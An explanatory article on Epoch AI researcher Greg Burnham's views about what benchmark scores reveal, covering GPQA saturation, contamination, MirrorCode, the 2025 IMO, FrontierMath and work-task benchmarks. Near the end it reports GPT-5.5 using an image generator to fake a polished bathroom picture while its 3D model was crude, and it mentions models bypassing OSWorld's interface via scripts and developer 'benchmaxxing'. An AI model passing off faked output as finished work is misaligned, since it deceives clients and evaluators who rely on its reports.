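# Greg Burnham on What Benchmark Scores Can Tell Forecasters of AI Progress

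## What does Greg Burnham think a benchmark score can tell you?

Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Burnham writes about how to interpret the scores mostly in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch's weekly opinion newsletter. According to the newsletter's page, the posts give their authors' views, which Epoch doesn't necessarily endorse.

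Burnham also builds benchmarks. This work includes reviewing every problem that goes into FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, and designing a set of chess puzzles. According to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, Burnham and Ou reported on a test in which models played the board game Earthborne Rangers thirty times without improving. A reader might fairly give slightly less weight to Burnham's views on benchmarks, because people who make tests for a living have reasons to think tests are worth making, and Burnham is openly optimistic about them.

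### The basic terms

Burnham's favourite example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhD-level training in the relevant field get about 65% of them right, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, part of a UK government library of AI tests. Skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Most published scores come from the "Diamond" subset, which contains 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right.

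GPQA Diamond is now clearly saturated, meaning that top systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. In the final table of Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best seventeen models all score between 92.4% and 95.5%, a gap of six questions. Treating the 198 questions as a random sample gives a score of 94% a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so most of the ranking at the top could be luck.

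High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. For example, according to Epoch AI's notes on its benchmark data, developers have tuned many models on mathematical material that may overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition-style problems. It is hard for outsiders to tell contamination from real improvement. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute how quickly reasoning tests stop being useful to both.

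Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) criticized reading tests for machines on this ground. Their designers had never specified what a reader should understand from a story, so a good score didn't show that a system had understood one. Generalization means success on tasks that differ from those a model was trained or tested on. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham gives the example of models improving at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, although it seems unlikely that any developer trained them on that game.

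### A rule for reading a score

In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* (2026), Burnham proposes a deliberately modest rule. If a model does well on a benchmark, it can generally do similar tasks, unless the developer cheated by training it on the test itself. A broader claim, such as that the model can do a scientist's job, needs a separate argument.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond in Artificial Analysis' runs. By Burnham's rule, someone who gives that model a self-contained graduate-level science problem, even one that calls for a specialist, should expect a correct answer. But Burnham says "the benchmark was never going to tell you" how much this would help a working chemist, or a biologist who has moved into chemistry. GPQA questions are already fully specified, while a good part of research is working out what to ask and which facts are relevant.

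Strictly speaking, even Burnham's version claims slightly more than the result directly supports. Each GPQA question comes with four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%, and the result shows that the model can pick the right answer out of four. Inferring that it could solve the same problem without the options is a small extrapolation, though probably a safe one.

Everyone can agree that a model that passes a test can do very similar tasks, but Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer at Epoch who appears in the same episode, asked what counts as very similar. Burnham has no formula for this. He advises people who design benchmarks to directly test something people already care about, so that nobody has to extrapolate far. Each of the Open Problems is one that some mathematician would like to see solved, and a solution matters whether or not the model can do anything else. The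 practical advice for readers is to look at the actual tasks before drawing conclusions, which Aspen Digital (2025) also recommends in a guide for the general public.

Burnham concedes that extrapolating from a benchmark score to other kinds of task has worked lately. Coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, are useful for many jobs that don't much resemble any public benchmark. But AI companies may be training on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see. If so, those jobs fall inside the training distribution (the range of tasks and text a model was trained on), and the agents' success is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems.

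There is also a grey area between honest training and cheating. In the August post, Burnham describes "benchmaxxing", where developers chase high scores while their models lag at the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. The score may well still show that a model can answer questions like those on the benchmark, since it was drilled on similar ones, but wider inferences about its ability go wrong.

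### Why saturation worries Burnham less than most

Anson Ho, the Epoch researcher who hosted the episode, opened by saying that most benchmarks now last a matter of months, and a very good one perhaps a year or two. Burnham thinks people have overreacted. He says GPQA appeared at the end of 2023, before anyone had today's reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer), and saturated only in the winter of 2025.

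The scores Vals AI recorded fit this dating well. GPT-4o, from May 2024, got 50%. The early reasoning model o1 got 73%, a big jump that still left room for improvement, whereas o1 saturated some mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reached 92%. Burnham attributes GPQA's longevity to expensive preparation. Specialists reviewed every question and attempted questions from other fields, so the makers knew that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

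Burnham thinks even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it gives people a number where they had only a vague feeling that AI had become good at some kind of work. This seems right, but a score at the ceiling gives forecasters only a lower bound on what the model can do. They can't extend a trend line from that point, though they can run older models on the same test to find out how quickly the ability arrived.

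Burnham would have designers avoid wasted work by testing models on a "trial balloon", a handful of tasks from the harder end of the planned range, while they are still preparing the rest. If a model solves these tasks, the designers can change course early. As a cruder first step, Burnham would give a coding agent one such task by hand and see how far it gets.

### MirrorCode

Epoch's experience with MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows why such a check is useful. Adamczewski wanted a type of task that could be made harder almost without limit, and chose rebuilding existing programs.

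A model gets the documentation for a command-line program, some example inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. Without internet access, it must write a program that behaves identically. According to Epoch AI's description of the scoring, the new program counts as a solution only if its output matches the original's exactly on all of the hundreds or thousands of tests. The designers hold back an average of 34% of the tests so that a model can't pass by storing a table of known answers.

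Adamczewski had expected this to be very hard. By the May 2026 podcast, before the full release, models had solved many of the tasks from the early phase of the project. The hardest one they could definitely do was a converter for the text format Markdown, about 16,000 lines of code in the original. Adamczewski guessed that it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but called the guess extremely speculative. Models still could not produce programs of around 100,000 lines within a budget of a billion tokens, the small chunks of text that they read and write.

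The benchmark still had unsolved tasks at its full release in June, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56%, according to Epoch AI's June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) writes in the newsletter Import AI that the developers found leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. So although the late release meant that models could already solve the easy tasks, Epoch could still measure the year's progress by comparing new models with older ones.

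The most striking result is on gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than forty commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, though the best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a fail. Contamination is a concern because the target programs are open source and models have probably seen them in training. Epoch screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Epoch concludes that memorization doesn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helps.

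Applied to MirrorCode, Burnham's rule implies that we can expect current models to write a program if someone can specify precisely what it must do and it isn't too large. MirrorCode is much weaker evidence about most software work, which doesn't begin with a perfect specification and a working copy to check against.

### Can test-makers keep up?

Ho gave the pessimists' case on the podcast, which is that a serious benchmark can now cost millions of dollars and take six months to build, and models may have caught up by the time it is ready. Adamczewski added that benchmarks may explain a shrinking part of what people want to know about AI. Adamczewski had once expected a model that could answer half of GPQA to have far larger economic effects than it did.

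Burnham grants that benchmarks reveal a shrinking share of what models can do. But models can do so much more than before that the total amount benchmarks reveal is still growing, and Burnham even speaks of "a golden age of benchmarking". Burnham also suggests judging the cost of tests as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski largely agrees, because a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would hold something extremely valuable.

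That deals with cost better than with time. Adamczewski's best guess is that AI tools double the speed of building a benchmark, but Burnham says the bottleneck for Open Problems is thinking of suitable problems, and models have so far been little help with that. Burnham also argues that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a task they want done and it still fails, the task can be made into a benchmark. That is true, but it shows only that hard tests exist, and Ho asked whether anyone can finish one in time. METR's researchers evidently still find this difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the second half of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

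### A new recipe for reasoning tests

The classic reasoning test uses only text, takes an expert a few hours at most, is easy to grade, and contains tasks that human experts do better than AI. In the May 2026 Gradient Updates post *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, Burnham declares this combination obsolete and advises benchmark designers to give up at least one of these four features.

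Building a benchmark that isn't limited to text can take little effort. At a staff gathering, Epoch's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. Top models scored around 40%, though the task seems to take people well under half an hour.

For longer tasks, Burnham suggests games, especially card games such as Magic: the Gathering, played many times in a row so that a model has a chance to learn. Epoch has since tried something similar with Slay the Spire, a video game built around collecting cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.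 So a test with longer tasks won't necessarily stay useful for long, although a difficulty setting helps.

When answers are hard to grade, Burnham would use judges from institutions that already have them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. He would like short-story competitions and law reviews to do the same.

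The remaining option is to set tasks beyond what human experts can do. The Open Problems are one example. Another is PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve other models through further training. It has a human baseline, but scores can keep rising after a model passes it.

Burnham admits that all of this takes more time and money than the old format, so the recipe doesn't resolve Ho's worry. Human judging is also slow, so when an unfamiliar company releases a cheap new model, nobody will be able to test it this way the same afternoon. Burnham considers that delay acceptable.

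## When does a higher score show a new capability?

A benchmark score can rise because models solve problems that none of them could solve before, which is a new capability. It can also rise because models more consistently solve problems they could already solve sometimes, which is a reliability gain. Forecasters need to know which has happened, because reliability can't improve further once models solve those problems every time. Burnham tried to separate the two in 2025, first with a mathematics contest and then with FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

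### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants three problems on each of two days, P1 to P3 on the first and P4 to P6 on the second, and four and a half hours each day to solve them. P3 and P6 are usually the hardest. Human experts mark each written proof out of seven, and a correct answer without a proof earns one point at most.

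In a preview for Epoch AI, Burnham gave odds for how two kinds of AI system would do in the July 2025 contest. One was AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had solved four of the six problems in 2024 with help from a separate geometry program. The other was general-purpose language models, which had so far been poor at proofs.

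| Burnham's forecast | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google releases its results | 70% | Google announced a language model's results instead |
| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity, on the same condition | 5% | As above |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Two language models solved five |
| A language model gives a creative solution, or solves P3 or P6 | 5% | Two language models solved P3 |

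Burnham warned beforehand that medals are "a fickle metric". The score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do, and humans and AI systems find different problems hard. In 2024, AlphaProof solved P6, which almost no contestants managed, but failed on P5, which about a third of contestants solved completely. Its P6 proof applied the given property repeatedly in a long case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the official marking guide. Burnham suspected that this style of proof was a dead end for most interesting mathematics. So an AI gold medal could mean a lot or very little, depending on which problems came up. Burnham hoped for a creative solution, which would have suggested that models could go well beyond their training data.

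Burnham reviewed the outcome three weeks after the contest, in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI had each solved P1 to P5, just enough for gold, and failed on P6. Burnham argued that this showed little progress, relying mainly on the difficulty ratings that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, gives to olympiad problems. Chen rated the five solved problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. P6 got a 50, which Chen has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. Before the contest, a Google language model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. So the contest had no problems in the range where moderate progress would have shown up.

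P3 was the hardest of the five, but its solution is fairly mechanical. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a), whatever a and b are. The question is how large f(n) can get compared with n. The obvious thing to try is plugging in convenient numbers:

- Setting both a and b to n shows that f(n) divides n^n.
- Trying prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
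- In the case where f(p) = 1, suppose that some odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a to n and b to r, r would have to divide r^n − 1. That is impossible, because r^n is a multiple of r. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
- A little more work shows that f(n) is never more than 4n, and an example reaches that limit.

Both companies' models and Chen's own solution follow this route with minor variations. The models had more trouble with P1, the easiest problem for humans. Chen handles the key step in one sentence by noticing something about the sides of a triangle, whereas the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

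Still, P3 was one of the two problems Burnham had named, so the event given a 5% chance did literally happen. Burnham doesn't revisit that forecast in the review, but one defence is that this P3 was unusually easy, judging by the ratings. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

This explains why the forecast missed, but the forecast was still wrong because it should have allowed for an easy P3. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved this P3 at least once in four attempts run by MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems. In each attempt, the model chose the best of 32 drafts. The forecast went wrong because it used a problem's position on the paper to judge its difficulty. If Burnham had instead specified a difficulty rating of at least 35, no language model would have met the condition, unless one of the proofs counted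 as creative.

### Should the gold medals have moved forecasts?

There is a reasonable case that forecasters should have updated on the olympiad result. Burnham's central guess was that AI would solve three problems, but two companies' models solved five, with one submission each and no logical gaps. Burnham agrees that anyone who didn't know AI could solve medium-difficulty olympiad problems should have updated, and considers the result a real and interesting gain in reliability. No program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, but mathematicians have very clear criteria for a valid one. If models can learn to meet such criteria, they may become reliable in other fields where experts can recognize good work.

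Evidence from outside the contest also pointed towards faster progress. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, another Google system, on 67 research problems. By late May 2025 it had matched the best known results on 36 of them and slightly improved on those for another 23. Burnham had set AlphaEvolve aside in the preview because it worked on numerical problems whose solutions an algorithm can check, which is quite different from writing proofs.

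The journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected AI to have a limited impact on mathematics when he started reporting on the subject in autumn 2025. In *Transformation*, a series of dispatches for Quanta, he recalls concluding over the following months that fundamental change was coming. Burnham claimed only that this contest was weak evidence, which seems right, but a forecaster who treated the medals as a sign of faster progress would have ended up closer to the truth.

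### How much of FrontierMath was within reach?

Burnham could measure reliability more directly with FrontierMath. Its main part, Tiers 1–3, had 290 private problems in October 2025, with answers that are mostly large integers or complicated expressions. A model has almost no chance of guessing these, so even one correct answer in many attempts is evidence that it can sometimes solve the problem.

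In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Burnham counted the FrontierMath problems that any model had solved at least once. The best score in a single run at the time was 29%. He reasoned that if current models can sometimes find the right ideas for a problem, future models will probably solve it reliably.

Burnham began by running OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times and calculating pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. Earlier experiments on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N goes up by about the same amount each time N doubles. If that held here, enough attempts would eventually solve everything. But the gains shrank:

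| Attempts (N) | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling N (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. Burnham therefore expected the next doubling to add roughly half a point, later doublings to add little, and GPT-5's score to level off below 50%. As a check, he picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none.

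Next, Burnham added 95 runs of other models and setups that Epoch had accumulated. All the runs combined had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Models from different companies mostly solved the same problems, and the 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one that no other run had. ChatGPT Agent was the exception. It solved 14 problems that nothing else had, probably because it was the only system that could search the web.

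Burnham's last step was to estimate what unlimited further attempts would add. Extrapolating the shrinking gains gave about 7 more points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together, which brought the total to 64%. He had no good data for all the other models, so he assumed they would add another 6 points, the same as for ChatGPT Agent, making 70%. This total is generous in one respect, because it assumes that the different models' extra solutions never overlap. He then allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which left 20% that were sound but probably out of reach for the models of October 2025.

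This gives forecasters a test to apply to later models. If a new model's gains come from the 165 problems that some model had already solved, the new model is more reliable, but if they come from the 125 that none had solved, it can probably do something new.

A calculation in Burnham's footnotes implies that the distinction between greater reliability and a new capability is not always clear, because greater reliability at single steps can look like a new capability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts, so 32 runs would almost certainly all fail. If the chance per step rises to 90%, the model will solve the problem about a third of the time.

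### The 2026 audit

A larger difficulty is that many of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher for Tiers 1–3, where Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed another 5, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That is 43% of the problems, while Burnham had allowed for 10%.

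Epoch AI hasn't published how many of the 128 faulty problems were among the 125 that no model had solved. Based on the totals alone, it could be anywhere from none to almost all. Some overlap is likely, since Epoch reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version. If the two groups were largely the same, models could already solve nearly every sound problem in October 2025.

Burnham's 70% is still a reasonable estimate of what the models of the time could have scored on the original benchmark, errors included, but the 20% figure is no longer supported. If the cap was 70%, the share of problems that were sound but out of the models' reach could be anywhere from zero to 30%.

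The audit also makes it hard to apply Burnham's test. In June 2026, by Epoch's own measurement, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, or about 248 of the 285 remaining private problems. At most 165 of those were among the ones solved in 2025, so Fable 5 solved at least 83 that no earlier run had. This gain may not show a new capability, because Epoch may have corrected all 83 since then, and the 2025 models might have solved them too if the problems had been sound. To find out, someone would have to run those older models many times on the corrected problems.

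Later models have little room left to improve. On Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems, Fable 5 scored 88% in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 97.6% for that model, which works out to 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Problems that nobody has solved

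FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids part of this difficulty. When a model solves a problem that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, the result is new regardless of the model's success rate. Epoch released a pilot version in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems at the end of July.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a three-person editorial board sorts them by importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". A computer program checks each solution. According to the FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, most problems therefore ask for a specific object or algorithm, and many important questions don't fit this format. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a program could check. Partly for these reasons, the collection is better for finding individual achievements than for producing a score, and Epoch doesn't report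 percentages.

Judging the achievements has been difficult. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture from 2019 that its authors had tried several times to prove. Epoch later dropped the problem because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. It had already dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution for a similar reason. These decisions may well be correct, but forecasters should be careful with a record from which curators remove problems after AI has solved them, because problems that AI hasn't solved may not get the same scrutiny.

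It is also often unclear whether humans or AI solved a problem. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems page, Epoch at first credited AI only when it worked completely autonomously. In August 2026 it credited humans with a problem about the Mathieu group M23, although one of the authors said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for results that people would probably not have reached without AI.

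In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026), Burnham and Adamczewski instead used 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for difficulty and importance. Solutions had to be proofs or disproofs in Lean. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none.

With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five. It succeeded every time on two of them but only once in three attempts on two others, so even on research-level problems a single run can understate what a model can sometimes do. The paper described AI breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". That description was soon out of date, as by 29 October Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

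### Does AI have new ideas?

A solution to an unsolved problem may still use only familiar methods. Burnham had been looking for creativity in AI models since before the 2025 olympiad. In October 2025, Burnham reviewed Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that its creativity was limited; the review is listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. On 14 August 2026, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that, judging as well as possible from mathematicians' descriptions, all of AI's insights so far were of a kind that humans regularly have. One purpose of the Open Problems is to reveal when this changes.

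Nine days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a question open since 1947. Alpöge had worked with Claude. In September, OpenAI's mathematicians and 10,000 AI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, by finding a "singularity" in the equations of fluid flow. As recently as January, Burnham and the mathematician Daniel Litt had discussed on Epoch AI's podcast whether AI could ever solve one of these problems. OpenAI quotes Burnham as saying "end of one era, start of another" in its September announcement of Astra.

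On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Burnham's explanation of the 2025 gold medals, that the problems happened to suit AI, is much harder to apply to the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar point. Yudkowsky says one could ask of earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. He adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in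 2035.

AI can now help solve the hardest known problems, but this doesn't settle whether it has new ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That sounds like "human + AI" under Epoch's September policy.

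The proof's length isn't evidence of originality either. An OpenAI model's proof resolving one of the Erdős problems earlier in 2026 took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. Nobody has yet produced a version of the Riemann hypothesis proof that mathematicians can read. Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

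## Why can scores rise faster than practical usefulness?

A model's benchmark score can rise while the model remains little help with the job the benchmark seems to represent. Researchers call this mismatch the benchmark-reality gap. Much of the gap arises because the tasks are often simpler and tidier than the benchmark's name suggests.

### A computer-use test that scripts can partly solve

OSWorld is a popular test of whether AI can use a computer. A model gets a virtual machine running Linux and a task, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. A program then checks only the final state of the machine. Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks and found that most are realistic but would take a person only a few minutes.

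In one task, the model must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this by clicking and typing in the spreadsheet program, but a model can find the file and edit it with a short Python script, and the checker accepts the result. So a model that gets better at Python can score higher without getting better at using a graphical interface. Epoch estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

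About 10% of the tasks also had serious errors. An update in July 2025 changed most of the instructions, and the developers later changed another 10%. Part of any improvement in scores could therefore come from repairs to the test.

Epoch still thought that much of the rise in scores, from under 10% to almost 70%, came from better computer use. Later results support this. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86% among models that had no special channel for running code. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Epoch had seen some models without code tools download spreadsheet packages anyway.

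### Three tests of paid work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of professional work outside coding. Florian Brand is a PhD student at Trier University who works on evaluating language models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 480 from investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
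| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Written answers |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the output with a professional's | Experts compare the output with a professional's | An AI model checks the output against a list of criteria |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

For GDPval, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and had experts write tasks for occupations with a lot of digital work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list while following international health standards. Graders choose whether they prefer the model's version or the professional's, or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties.

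The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from the freelancing platform Upwork, for which clients paid about $600 on average. In one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

APEX-Agents gives the model a deliberately messy set of files. In one task, the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU privacy law, using a folder that also contains another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. An AI grader can check this kind of answer fairly objectively because the criteria are specific facts. But the developers used AI to help make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of real work.

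Brand and Burnham also suspected that some scores understated what models could do. The first Remote Labor Index runs, for example, gave models an hour per project and little of the relevant software.

### Changed workflows or automated professions?

In all three benchmarks, the model gets one set of instructions and submits one finished result. It can't ask the client to clarify or revise a draft after getting comments, and it doesn't have to consider a company's wider strategy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also make the tasks easier by supplying only relevant files. Brand and Burnham expected higher scores to go along with real usefulness, but for these reasons argued that even near-perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession.

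They compared the three benchmarks with SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix described problems in existing software. Fixing a bug is similarly self-contained and is only part of a programmer's job. Once models became good at it, programmers spent less time writing code and more time delegating and checking. Burnham, who credits Brand with the analogy on Epoch AI's podcast, expects the work of consultants and lawyers to change similarly if models saturate the three benchmarks.

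Suppose self-contained tasks take up 40% of an analyst's week. A model that did them all perfectly would save at most 40% of the analyst's time. A model that matched a professional on three-quarters of them would save less, because the analyst would have to check everything to find the quarter that fell short. Checking may also take longer outside software. Programmers can often run automatic tests, but a lawyer has no equivalent for a memo, so the analogy with software could overstate the time saved.

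### Did people expect too much?

Tom Adamczewski thinks misreadings explain only part of the gap. On the podcast, he said that in 2020 he would have expected models that could answer half of GPQA to have far larger economic effects than they have had, and he conceded that this was partly naive. But he also sees a pattern in which designers try to capture a broad ability, models do very well on the test, and the practical impact falls short. He suspects that fitting the complexity of long, real-world tasks into a benchmark is inherently difficult.

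His other example was GDPval, which OpenAI presented as something like a leading indicator of automation. Adamczewski saw little sign of the expected effects in productivity statistics. Burnham blamed the catchy name. He distinguished the benchmark's core goal, showing whether people can hand over self-contained digital tasks to AI, from its stretch goal of predicting automation. In his experience, models had become much better over the previous year at writing reports that would take him less than a day.

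In reply to the broader worry, Burnham said people have always expected too much from benchmarks. His own earlier research criticized the tests of around 2019, when it wasn't clear that scores correlated with anything useful, and he thinks today's are much better. He also said AI has had a real impact, since companies have committed enormous resources to it and consumers as well as investors are now paying for it. He thinks people who saw GPQA scores as a sign of something big were roughly right, even if they were wrong about its form and timing.

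The revenue is better evidence for this than the investment. Investors pay for what they think AI will do later, an opinion they may have based partly on benchmarks. Customers are more likely to be paying for something they can already use. But revenue doesn't show that any particular score was a good guide to how useful a model would be, which is what Adamczewski doubts.

Winograd schemas are puzzles that test whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" means the jug, but changing "tall" to "short" makes "it" mean the cupboard. Solving these puzzles takes some knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Burnham recalled a list of conditions for the arrival of artificial general intelligence that included a high score on them. Models reached such scores, and the world didn't change overnight. But Burnham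 thinks the result correctly showed that a major obstacle, computers' inability to use language flexibly, was disappearing.

Adamczewski answered that if AI had stopped improving at the level needed to do well on Winograd schemas, it wouldn't have had much impact. Burnham allowed that a narrow version of this might be true, but said that GPT-4-level models would still have brought a lot of economic change as people worked out how to use them. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because GPT-4 could do much more than resolve pronouns. A model could do well on the schemas and still lack many other abilities it needed to be useful.

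The researcher James Fodor goes further than Adamczewski, arguing in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) that benchmarks are unsuited to measuring general competence, partly because small changes to a problem can make models fail. Burnham can accept the main claim because his rule covers only tasks similar to the benchmark's.

The point about small changes is more serious, because if they often cause failures, even Burnham's narrow rule is unsafe. Epoch AI's May post on reasoning benchmarks includes his observation that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one question from a set of school-level maths problems wrong. He also notes that some models recommend walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Such mistakes seem to him to be getting harder to find, and he suspects that models would often catch them during longer work. If he is right, the rule holds well enough for most purposes, though a user still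 shouldn't assume that a model will get every similar question right.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index is a tougher test of these arguments than GPQA, because its tasks come from paid work. When it appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On the podcast in May 2026, Burnham called the models' failures dramatic and said the models were "not even so close" to doing such work. One system, asked to draw the Superman logo, had produced an unrecognizable blob.

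By July, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the original score from just over a year earlier.

Better test conditions explain some of the rise. For the July results, the testers gave models up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and had a second AI agent criticize each draft. But the models clearly improved too. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, although Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50.

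Lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain the rise, at least up to July, because people judged the work. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software.

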